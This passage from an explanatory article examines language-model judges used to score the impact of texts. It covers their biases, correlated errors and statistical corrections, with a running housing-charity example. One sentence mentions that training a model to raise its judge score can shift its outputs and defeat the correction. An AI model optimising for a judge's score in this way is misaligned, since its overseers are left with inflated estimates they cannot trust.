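Accuracy on pairs also ignores the size of the difference within each pair. Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of papers. In nine of them the papers differ by 30 citations and the judge is right. In the tenth they differ by 3,000 and it is wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, but always choosing the other paper would have yielded 2,730 more citations. Citations are very unevenly distributed, and impact probably is too, so a judge used to choose projects should be tested on the total value of its choices as well as its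 accuracy.

### Predicting effects on people

Outside research, some of the best records come from experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts. Unlike any of the studies of research ideas, these experiments have a baseline, which is the group that didn't get the message. The difference between the groups is therefore the message's realised impact on whatever the experiment measured.

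In an early test, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Many of these tested whether a short text changed people's attitudes or intentions. Across 476 measured effects, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training ended, so the accuracy is unlikely to come from the model having memorized the results.

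This is much better than the results for research ideas, but the task may well be easier. The prediction is of an average over many people answering a question minutes after reading a text, and one odd respondent hardly changes that average. A new research method can fail because of a single detail that nobody thought about. People's answers are also far from the effects that expected impact is about, since a reader who says that she intends to get vaccinated, or to challenge her eviction, may not do so.

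Field experiments are a closer test of predicted impact because they measure real behaviour. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a model on 319 field experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. Performance was very uneven, which the paper linked to factors such as gender, ethnicity and social norms, so the predictions could be unreliable for some groups of people despite the 78% average. The model may also have read about some of the results, since the experiments came from well-known papers.

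Clicks are a still narrower outcome, but websites record many of them. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2025) tested models on headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. Models that were only prompted picked the headline that attracted more clicks at most 65% of the time, while models trained on earlier experiments did so about 82% to 84% of the time. Training on past outcomes gave a similar advantage in the research studies. As a measure of impact, though, clicks have the same fault as thumbs-up ratings, because people click on misleading headlines.

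For rare or future harms, there may be no outcome to test predictions against. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models to estimate the risk of cyberattacks that use AI. The Delphi method asks a panel of experts for estimates, shows them each other's reasons and lets them revise, but here language models playing different specialists replaced the experts. Lorenz and Fritz couldn't check the risk estimates directly, so they tested the panels on how AI systems had performed on cybersecurity tasks, where the results were known. These estimates correlated with the actual results at between 0.87 and 0.95.

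A high correlation is a good sign, but it does not show that the estimates are calibrated. If the panel had put every success rate at half its true value, the correlation would still have been perfect, but any damage estimate calculated from those rates would have been half what it should be. The harm from an attack also depends on who attempts it, what they target and how quickly the defenders respond, and performance on test tasks does not measure any of these.

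## How consistent and how biased are the judge's scores?

Suppose a judge scores the same reply to the tenant three times and gives +12, +17 and +22. Averaging the scores reduces this random variation, but it would not reduce a bias, such as scoring every reply with headings and bullet points 5 points too high.

A judge can be very consistent and still badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for repeatability, where 1 means verdicts never change when the judge sees the same items again. But it chose the answer in one particular position in the prompt about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared equally often in both positions.

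Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate chance from bias by sending each prompt twice. They gave judges pairs of answers with a known better one, then changed something that should not affect the verdict, such as adding an invented citation. Their measure is

Excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a plain repeat

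Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when it scores the same items again, and 26 when the citation is added. The citation then accounts for at least 16 of those changes, and possibly slightly more, because chance sometimes reverses a change the citation caused.

They tested two older judges and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts.

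| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
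| Names of well-known models on the answers | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |

### Does the same text get the same score?

The simplest way to test repeatability is to send the same prompt several times. The result depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A low temperature makes scores look steadier without making them more accurate. It also hides which verdicts were close, which is useful information when estimating impact.

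Other tests change something that shouldn't affect the scores. A tester can reword the instructions, rearrange the prompt, or score the same texts from 1 to 5 and then from 1 to 100 to see whether they rank the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes sensitivity to the scoring scale in its audit of judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested the effect of layout on typed decision models, a kind of judge that is cheap to run and returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rearranging the same material changed about 5% of the models' verdicts.

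Consistent verdicts across reworded prompts can mean very little, because a judge that always picks answer A gives the same verdict however the question is worded. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites a study of reworded prompts in which eight of nine judges fell into this pattern when comparing pairs.

In February 2026, RAND, an American research institute, released a free tool for running these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model alters a sample of graded texts, a person can check the alterations, and the judge then grades the altered texts. Most kinds of alteration should leave the grade unchanged, but one kind rewrites the text so that it deserves the opposite verdict.

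Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays and on two sets of answers to harmful requests, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected score.

| Change to the text | Essays, scored 1 to 6 | HarmBench, yes or no | FORTRESS, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copies) | 38% | 68% | 83% |
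| Spacing or indentation | 43% | 56% | 78% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | 43% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 48% | – | 73% |
| Verdict reversed | – | 63% | 50% |

The figures only partly support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that judges do better with yes/no questions than with a six-point scale, and that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing. Guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right but only a sixth of the essay marks. Judges did no better on identical copies of the essays than on re-spaced ones, so spacing can't explain the low essay figures. The tool counts matches with an expected score, so a judge that gives the same wrong mark every time also fails. HarmBench is the only set where judges look clearly worse after layout changes than after either paraphrasing or no change.

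Most of the tests also used only about ten items, so a single item can move a judge's result by 10 percentage points. The essay marks were often close even when wrong. On essays written to match each score level, the judges' average error was between a quarter and half a mark. An impact score on an open scale will rarely repeat exactly, so its spread over several runs is more informative than the share of exact matches.

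The results for reversed answers are more worrying, because on FORTRESS the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time. A judge that failed similarly in the tenant's case would give "you can stay" and "you must leave" much the same score.

A further test used 32 transcripts of AI agents at work, 16 altered to break a rule and 16 altered to comply. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations, and the other three judges each caught 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of the compliant transcripts, while the others each flagged one. No judge did best on everything, and the cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, was among the most reliable.

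### Order

The best-known bias of model judges is sensitivity to the order of the answers, which is also the bias that has faded the most. Swapping the answers changed 37 more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, but at most 6 more for the judges from 2026. The bias still varies a lot between models, even from the same company. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the choices of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split between the two positions, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.2 points away.

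Judges tend to be more sensitive to the order of the answers when the comparison is harder. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of ordinary chat answers and 17% of harder items such as mathematics and coding. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 8% to 25%, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder items. Deciding which of two decent texts will do more good is probably more like the harder items.

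All eight typed decision models were biased by order too, with an excess of 8 to 24 verdicts per 100. Their bias matters for impact scoring because it needs many comparisons, and a typical 2026 language model costs 37 times as much per judgment as they do. Every prompt in the study told the judge to ignore the order, so that instruction is not enough to prevent the bias.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge to compare each pair in both orders. When a judge returns probabilities, averaging the two removes the bias by construction, and in Lukassen and colleagues' tests this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Soumik tested a cruder rule that declares a tie whenever the two verdicts disagree. The rule raised five judges' agreement with people on ordinary chat answers by 0.7 to 4.7 points, but on a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, it cut accuracy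 by 1.5 to 11.1 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't need a winner in every pair, so it largely avoids this problem by counting conflicting verdicts as one win for each text.

### Length and formatting

Soumik tested whether judges reward long answers, as developers often assume. The test used 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

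| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer, but by a net difference of only six pairs, which might be chance. The newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study show the same bias much more clearly. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 75% when the padding was on the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the older bias towards longer answers, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the padding was on the worse answer. A test that pads only worse answers would miss the newer bias, because a judge biased against padding would look accurate.

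Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). But they used ordinary answers, in which length and quality vary together, so Soumik's pairs isolate length better. All five of Soumik's judges usually preferred a complete answer to one cut to 40% of its length, which shows that they can tell padding from substance to some extent.

Adjusting win rates statistically for length can reduce length bias. None of the prompting methods that Soumik compared reduced it in every judge. Comparing texts of similar length avoids most of the bias but isn't always possible. Some penalty for padding is reasonable when estimating impact, because a tenant reading a padded answer may stop before the sentence that matters.

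Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama 3.3 70B, where the two were about equal. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which marks headings, bold type and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Putting every text into the same format before judging would remove the differences that cause this bias.

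### The judge's own text

Measuring whether a judge favors its own writing is difficult because a good model may write better. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions. They adjusted for how generous each judge was and compared its scores with the other judges' scores for the same captions. All 12 rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. For InternVL2.5-8B, the gap was about three standard deviations, close to the largest possible with 12 judges, but this doesn't show how large the gap was in points.

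A second study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found no such preference. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from 200 prewritten sentences, then rated all the sets without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own sets higher ratings on average, by as much as 1.09 points on a seven-point scale. But nearly every judge liked the sets made by Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest gap. The average difference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

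Both results may be right. The story sets contained none of the models' own wording, while the captions did, so the preference may depend on familiar phrasing. It may also arise because a model misses the same errors when judging as when writing. Koyama and colleagues give an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption with an invented detail and gave it an exceptionally high score. Similarly, a model that has wrongly learned that a landlord can evict without a reason could write that advice and then score it highly.

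The usual remedy for this bias is to use a judge from another model family. Families can be hard to define, though, since companies reuse each other's components and training data. LLaVA models tended to favor one another's captions, possibly for this reason. Koyama and colleagues also tried a weighted panel of different models, which reduced the bias without lowering the scores' agreement with human ratings.

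### Authorship labels

Telling a judge who wrote something affects the score it gives. Chae and colleagues took sets that a judge had rated about equally and labeled them either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the rating by 0.43 points out of seven on average, and all ten judges shifted in that direction. The set's actual source had no measurable effect.

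A repeat of the experiment used 90 research proposals, and its ratings are the closest thing in any of these studies to an impact score. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised ratings of novelty by 0.24 points and excitement by 0.21, and lowered feasibility by 0.12. It raised expected effectiveness by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. The small effect on expected effectiveness is mildly reassuring, but this is one experiment, and a judge's single impact score might also reflect novelty or excitement.

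Hiding the author's name is easy, but Chae and colleagues leave open whether it reliably removes the bias, since writing style can still reveal the author. Hiding the name can also remove information relevant to impact. For example, a housing charity's guide will reach more tenants than an unknown blogger's, so the judge may need the expected number of readers. The person running the test can provide that figure without naming the author.

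### Tone and citations

An emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, the median 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer. The rewrite may also have made it less clear, so tone alone might account for much less than the full 67-point drop.

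An invented citation also made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose an answer, whereas the newer judges usually chose the answer without one. Their median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse answer had the citation and fell to 31% when the better one did. Distrusting an invented source may be sensible, and the study didn't test real citations for comparison.

For advice, a confident tone is probably the bigger risk. The housing client's nine legal grounds, for example, were confidently worded and partly wrong. Lukassen and colleagues did not test confidence separately. The effects of padding and citations have both reversed, so older findings about confident answers may not hold for current judges either.

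A possible remedy is to rewrite all the texts in the same neutral style before the judge scores them. Chae and colleagues did this with the research proposals, using a model that was not one of the judges, but did not measure how much it reduced any bias. When the judge is estimating impact, rewriting also removes differences in tone that matter, because an angry reply might make the tenant more likely to fight her landlord, and a frightening one might make her leave.

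### Language

In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared good answers with deliberately damaged versions in four languages.

| Language | Chose the undamaged answer | Same verdict after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82% | 63% |
| Hindi | 84% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% |

The judge's Swahili verdicts were slightly better than the coin flips KC compares them to, which would choose the undamaged answer only 50% of the time. The judge also chose answers padded with repeated sentences more often in Hindi (25% of the relevant comparisons) than in English (8%).

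All the pairs in each language came from ten good answers, and a larger model might do much better. For languages that fail such a test, KC recommends using a stronger judge, human judges or a combination of several judges. Impact scores could also be wrong if the references were in English and the new reply was in Swahili, because the score might reflect the judge's difficulty with Swahili rather than a difference in impact.

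### Why more judges help less than expected

Combining judges seems an obvious answer to all these problems. How well it works depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

Independent errors: σ² / *n*
Correlated errors: ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *n*

Averaging more judges reduces only the part of the error that the judges don't share. Suppose each judge's impact scores are typically off by 10 points. Averaging nine judges with independent errors would reduce this to 3.3 points. If the correlation between any two judges' errors were 0.39, the average would still be off by 6.8 points, and even an unlimited number of judges couldn't bring that below 6.2.

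In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The measured correlation between judges, ρ, was 0.39. A panel of *n* judges is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2.

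The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges had been just as accurate but made independent errors, the panel would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On two similar sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

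Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the majority view may not always have been right. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Voting by a panel does protect someone who doesn't know which judge is best, since the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies reduces the correlation between them, but in Kohli's panel the reduction was small, from an average of 0.44 for pairs from the same company to 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a substantially higher correlation among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Better models may therefore share more of the mistakes they still make.

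Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

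Forecasts are even more similar to impact estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. With errors that correlated, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 to be typical for people, but those figures may not be comparable. When an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters are all wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned independently.

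Averaging works best on biases that differ between judges. Each model favors its own captions, so a mixed panel can dilute that bias. Llama's bias toward long answers and Claude's slight bias against them also partly cancel out. But four of Soumik's five judges strongly favored formatted text, so a panel of those four would too.

### Which biases matter most for impact

Apart from the research proposals, none of these experiments asked judges about expected impact, so we can only infer how these biases affect impact scores. A bias that looks moderate in pairwise comparisons can become large on an impact scale. In the earlier example, one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale represented a tenfold increase in hours saved. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for formatted text, +0.76, is equivalent to the formatted version winning 88% of comparisons with an otherwise identical plain text, which is a difference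 of two units. Taken literally, this means that adding bullet points would multiply the estimated impact by 100.

The real effect is probably smaller, because biases mostly change close decisions. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Biases from format, length, language and authorship labels also largely cancel out when the new text and the references share these features, which is a good reason to match the references to the texts being scored.

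Order is probably the least serious problem for impact scores, since asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders deals with it and takes twice as many comparisons. Tone and length are harder to correct for because they affect readers as well as judges. Someone could score both the original reply and a neutral, shorter version, and ask a person to look at any large difference. That person would still need evidence about what tenants do to tell whether the difference is a bias or a real effect on tenants.

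Factual mistakes that all the judges share are likely to matter most. If every judge wrongly treats "no fault" evictions as still legal in England, they will all underrate the reply that tells the tenant she can stay. If they all underestimate how easily she could get help elsewhere, they will overrate every useful reply about housing. Swapping the order, hiding the author or adding a tenth judge would not correct either error. The Colombian study recommends using better individual models or giving them reliable sources. In the tenant's case, the second option would mean putting the current law in the judge's prompt.

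## How can the scores be checked and corrected with real outcomes?

A housing charity that runs a chatbot could have a judge score every reply, then phone some of the tenants a few months later to find out what happened. The replies it followed up form a gold set, which is a sample of outputs with trusted labels or observed outcomes. The charity can use the gold set to measure how far the judge's scores are from the outcomes and to correct the average score of all the replies, including those it didn't follow up.

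The charity has to pick the gold set at random. If it included only tenants who wrote back to say thank you, the outcomes would look too good and the judge would seem too harsh. Even a random sample can make outcomes look too good, because tenants who have lost their homes are harder to reach by phone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the main correction method is unbiased, but the proof assumes that outputs get labels purely at random.

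### Why agreement can mislead

People usually check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings. As with the cyberattack estimates, scores can correlate well with human ratings even if they are all too high or too low. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges with human raters. The correlations were positive but weak, at 0.275 for Llama 3 8B and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama's scores also averaged 23.04 points too high, and Qwen's 9.54.

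The share of verdicts on which a judge and people agree has a similar weakness. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that recognises 90% of good answers and 70% of bad ones. What it reports depends on how many of the answers are good:

| Answers that are good | Answers the judge calls good | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
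| 30% | 48% | 76% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% |

This judge scores a poor chatbot too high and a very good one too low, so it understates improvement. If a chatbot improved from 30% to 90% good answers, the judge's estimate would rise by 36 points instead of 60.

### Correcting the average

The main method for removing a judge's average error is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for scientific data of many kinds. For an average, the formula is

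Corrected mean = judge's mean over all outputs + mean of (outcome − judge score) over the gold set

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 replies scores with a mean of 6.0 and a variance of 4. The charity also has outcomes, on the same scale, for a separate random sample of 100 replies. The judge's scores for those 100 replies average 1.2 points higher than the outcomes, so the corrected mean is 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8.

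Both samples contribute to the uncertainty. If the judge's errors in the gold set have a variance of 2.25, the 95% interval is

4.8 ± 1.96 × √(2.25/100 + 4/1,000) = 4.8 ± 0.32

The charity could ignore the judge and average the 100 outcomes. If these have a variance of 5, the interval is ±0.44, and narrowing it to ±0.32 would take about 189 follow-up calls. Using the judge's scores therefore saves the charity about 89 calls. Scoring more replies would save few more, since even a million scores would narrow the interval only to ±0.29.

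The uncorrected scores give the narrowest interval, 6.0 ± 0.12, but it is centered on the wrong value. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found the same problem in a test on chatbot answers. In 50 runs, the 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the right value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

A poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the gold set alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

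Corrected mean = mean gold outcome + λ × (judge's mean over all outputs − judge's mean over the gold set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The variances in the charity's example imply a correlation of about 0.75 between scores and outcomes. The table compares the charity's judge with one whose scores vary as much but have a correlation of only 0.2 with outcomes.

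| Method | Interval if the correlation is 0.75 | Interval if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold outcomes alone | ±0.44 | ±0.44 |
| Original correction | ±0.32 | ±0.54 |
| Correction with the best weight | ±0.30 | ±0.43 |

With the weaker judge, a thousand scores add about as much information as four more phone calls. A judge of impact may realistically be this weak, because the scores from Jiang's general-purpose judge had correlations between −0.29 and +0.25 with later publications.

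### Correcting a ranking measure

Search engines are often judged by Precision@K, the share of the first K results that are relevant. People label single documents, but Precision@K applies to a whole search, so the original prediction-powered inference method doesn't fit directly. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the judge's probability that each of the top K documents is relevant to calculate the search's expected Precision@K. For K = 4, the calculation covers 16 combinations of relevant and irrelevant results, however many documents the search engine holds.

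On a public set of shopping searches, 30 human-labelled examples alone gave a standard error of 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled examples would have given. The judgments cost $946, which is a lot for the equivalent of 18 more labels. Judging only 3,000 searches reduced the error almost as much and would have cost about $47 at the same rate.

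Divekar also used the method to choose between three versions of a working search system, with 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgments. The raw judgments were too high for all three versions and did not show which was best. After correction, one version scored highest, and it raised daily sales by 4.07% in a live experiment. This is unusually good evidence because the labels measured relevance and the sales figures were a separate check, but it covers only one choice among three versions.

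### Finding out where the errors come from

Correcting the average can still leave individual scores wrong. In the charity's example, subtracting 1.2 points from every score leaves the standard deviation of the errors at 1.5 points and doesn't change the order of the replies.

Suppose the judge scores formatted replies 3 points too high and plain ones correctly, and 40% of the replies are formatted. This would produce the average error of 1.2 and nearly all of the variation in the errors. If a formatted reply scores 7 and a plain one scores 5, subtracting the average error gives 5.8 and 3.8. Their real values are 4 and 5, so the charity would still prefer the wrong reply. A separate correction for formatted replies would fix this, but someone first has to discover that formatting is the cause.

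The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a statistical framework for this job. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of several effects that a regression can estimate together:

Score = baseline + effect of the grader + effect of the model that wrote the text + effect of the question + effects of particular combinations

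The grader may be a person or a judge model, and comparing different pairings of graders and tested models can show whether a judge favours its own model family. Users can add other features, such as length, to the analysis. It gives a range for each effect and estimates the judge's faults and the tested models' quality together.

In one example from Dubois and colleagues, a standard measure of agreement between graders came out below zero. The regression showed that the human graders were consistently more generous than the judges, and agreement rose substantially once the researchers removed that difference. All their data were simulated, so the examples show that the method can find biases the researchers put there, but not how large such biases are in real judges.

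Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, applied a related model to real ratings. It assumes that people and judges respond to the same underlying quality, and that judges also respond to other features:

Judge's position = β × human position + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × bold text + …

Here β stretches or shrinks the scale, and each γ measures how much more a feature matters to the judge than to people. Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on two sets of human ratings, using 20 to 320 human labels to fit the correction. Even without the extra features, the corrected judgments matched people's ratings better than the raw ones. Putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison.

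With the features included, all six judges gave less credit for length than people did. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging answers and overvalued bold text. On technical questions the differences were not statistically significant, though the sample was smaller. The estimates also depend on the list of features, because a bias left off the list may show up as an effect of something else.

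When estimating impact, the choice of human label matters as much as the statistical method. Correcting a judge to match Chatbot Arena votes makes it better at predicting approval, but could make it worse at predicting impact.

### When the labels are wrong or missing

Every correction passes on the errors in its labels. If housing advisers rate the gold set and are 0.5 points too generous, the corrected mean will be 0.5 points too high no matter how many replies they rate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human raters can overlook misinformation and give too much weight to apparent authority.

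*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that a judge's agreement with human ratings can depend heavily on who the raters are. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so either panel would have passed the usual checks for noisy labels. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did, which suggests that the two panels were rating different things. Reports of a judge's agreement with humans therefore need to specify who the raters were.

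Observed outcomes aren't a matter of opinion, but measuring impact also requires a baseline. The charity could estimate one by giving the chatbot to half of a random group of tenants and its usual leaflet to the other half. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is enough, because the correction uses only the average impact in the gold set, but this estimate is much less precise. If outcomes have a variance of 5 in both groups, 100 tenants give an interval of ±0.88, and getting back to ±0.44 would take 400 tenants.

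Some effects take too long to measure. Landesberg and Narayan draw on the surrogate index from economics, which uses quick measurements to predict a slow outcome. The charity could use old case files to learn how a tenant's situation after three months relates to her situation after five years, then apply that relationship to new tenants. But a chatbot can improve the quick measurement and still worsen the slow outcome, even if the two usually improve together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. For example, a chatbot that urged every tenant to fight eviction might keep more of them in their homes for three months but leave them with legal debts that later force them out.

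Other effects leave no record. Follow-up calls won't reach the neighbour who heard the advice second-hand, or the tenant who read a bad answer, gave up and moved away. Statistical correction can't help with these effects, so a score that includes them relies on the judge's uncorrected prediction of them.

### When the outputs change

A correction is valid only for outputs like those in the gold set. Suppose the charity updates its chatbot and the share of formatted replies rises from 40% to 80%. The judge's average error grows from 1.2 to 2.4 points, but the old correction still subtracts 1.2. The corrected mean is now 1.2 points too high, and its interval doesn't account for this error. Training a model to raise its score can cause this kind of change.

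For yes-or-no verdicts, Lee and colleagues recommend an older correction from medical testing that can survive one sort of change:

Share that is good = (share called good + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₁ is the share of good answers that the judge labels good, and *q*₀ is the share of bad answers that it labels bad. The judge in the earlier table has *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7. If half the answers in the gold set are good, the judge labels 60% of them good, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 10 points. If 80% of the answers in a later batch are good, the judge labels 78% good. Subtracting 10 points gives 68%, which is 12 points too low, while the older formula gives the correct share, (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%.

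This protection can reduce precision. Chen and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is more precise when nothing has changed. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges with the older formula on Chatbot Arena, and none gave a more precise result than a direct estimate from the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than the direct estimate.

The older formula also fails if the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.528 on answers from one model and only 0.181 on answers from another. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave the wrong winner with apparently high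 confidence. Fiedler advises measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether they are similar enough to use the same rates for all.

The general remedy is to label a few new outputs after each change. Landesberg and Narayan test whether the average error after correction is still zero for each new system. In their benchmark, a correction fitted to one chatbot worked for three similar ones but failed for one told to be unhelpful, and the test detected the failure. The labels they treated as correct came from GPT-5, so the result shows that a cheap judge can be corrected to match an expensive one, which is easier than predicting real outcomes.

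Such a check can find large errors with a small sample. With the charity's figures, 25 new follow-ups would give about an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.9 points. The charity would still have to wait months for the outcomes, and the chatbot might have changed again by then.

### When the judge changes

Developers regularly replace their models, so the judge can change while the outputs stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of three judges gave the same research proposals. The table shows how the average score moved, in standard deviations, and how much of the top 30% changed. A judge doesn't repeat its own scores exactly, so some of that change would have happened without a new version. The last column gives the part due to the new version.

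| Judge | Average score | Top 30% that changed | Part due to the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average scores are a poor measure of the damage. Gemma's average hardly changed, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and it ranked many of them differently. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores useless, but a reader would have had no reason to suspect this from its comments, which were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it also found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones.

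To catch such changes, Zhang and Yang recommend keeping a fixed set of reference items that includes good, bad and ordinary examples. About 200 calls to the judge are enough for three checks, in this order:

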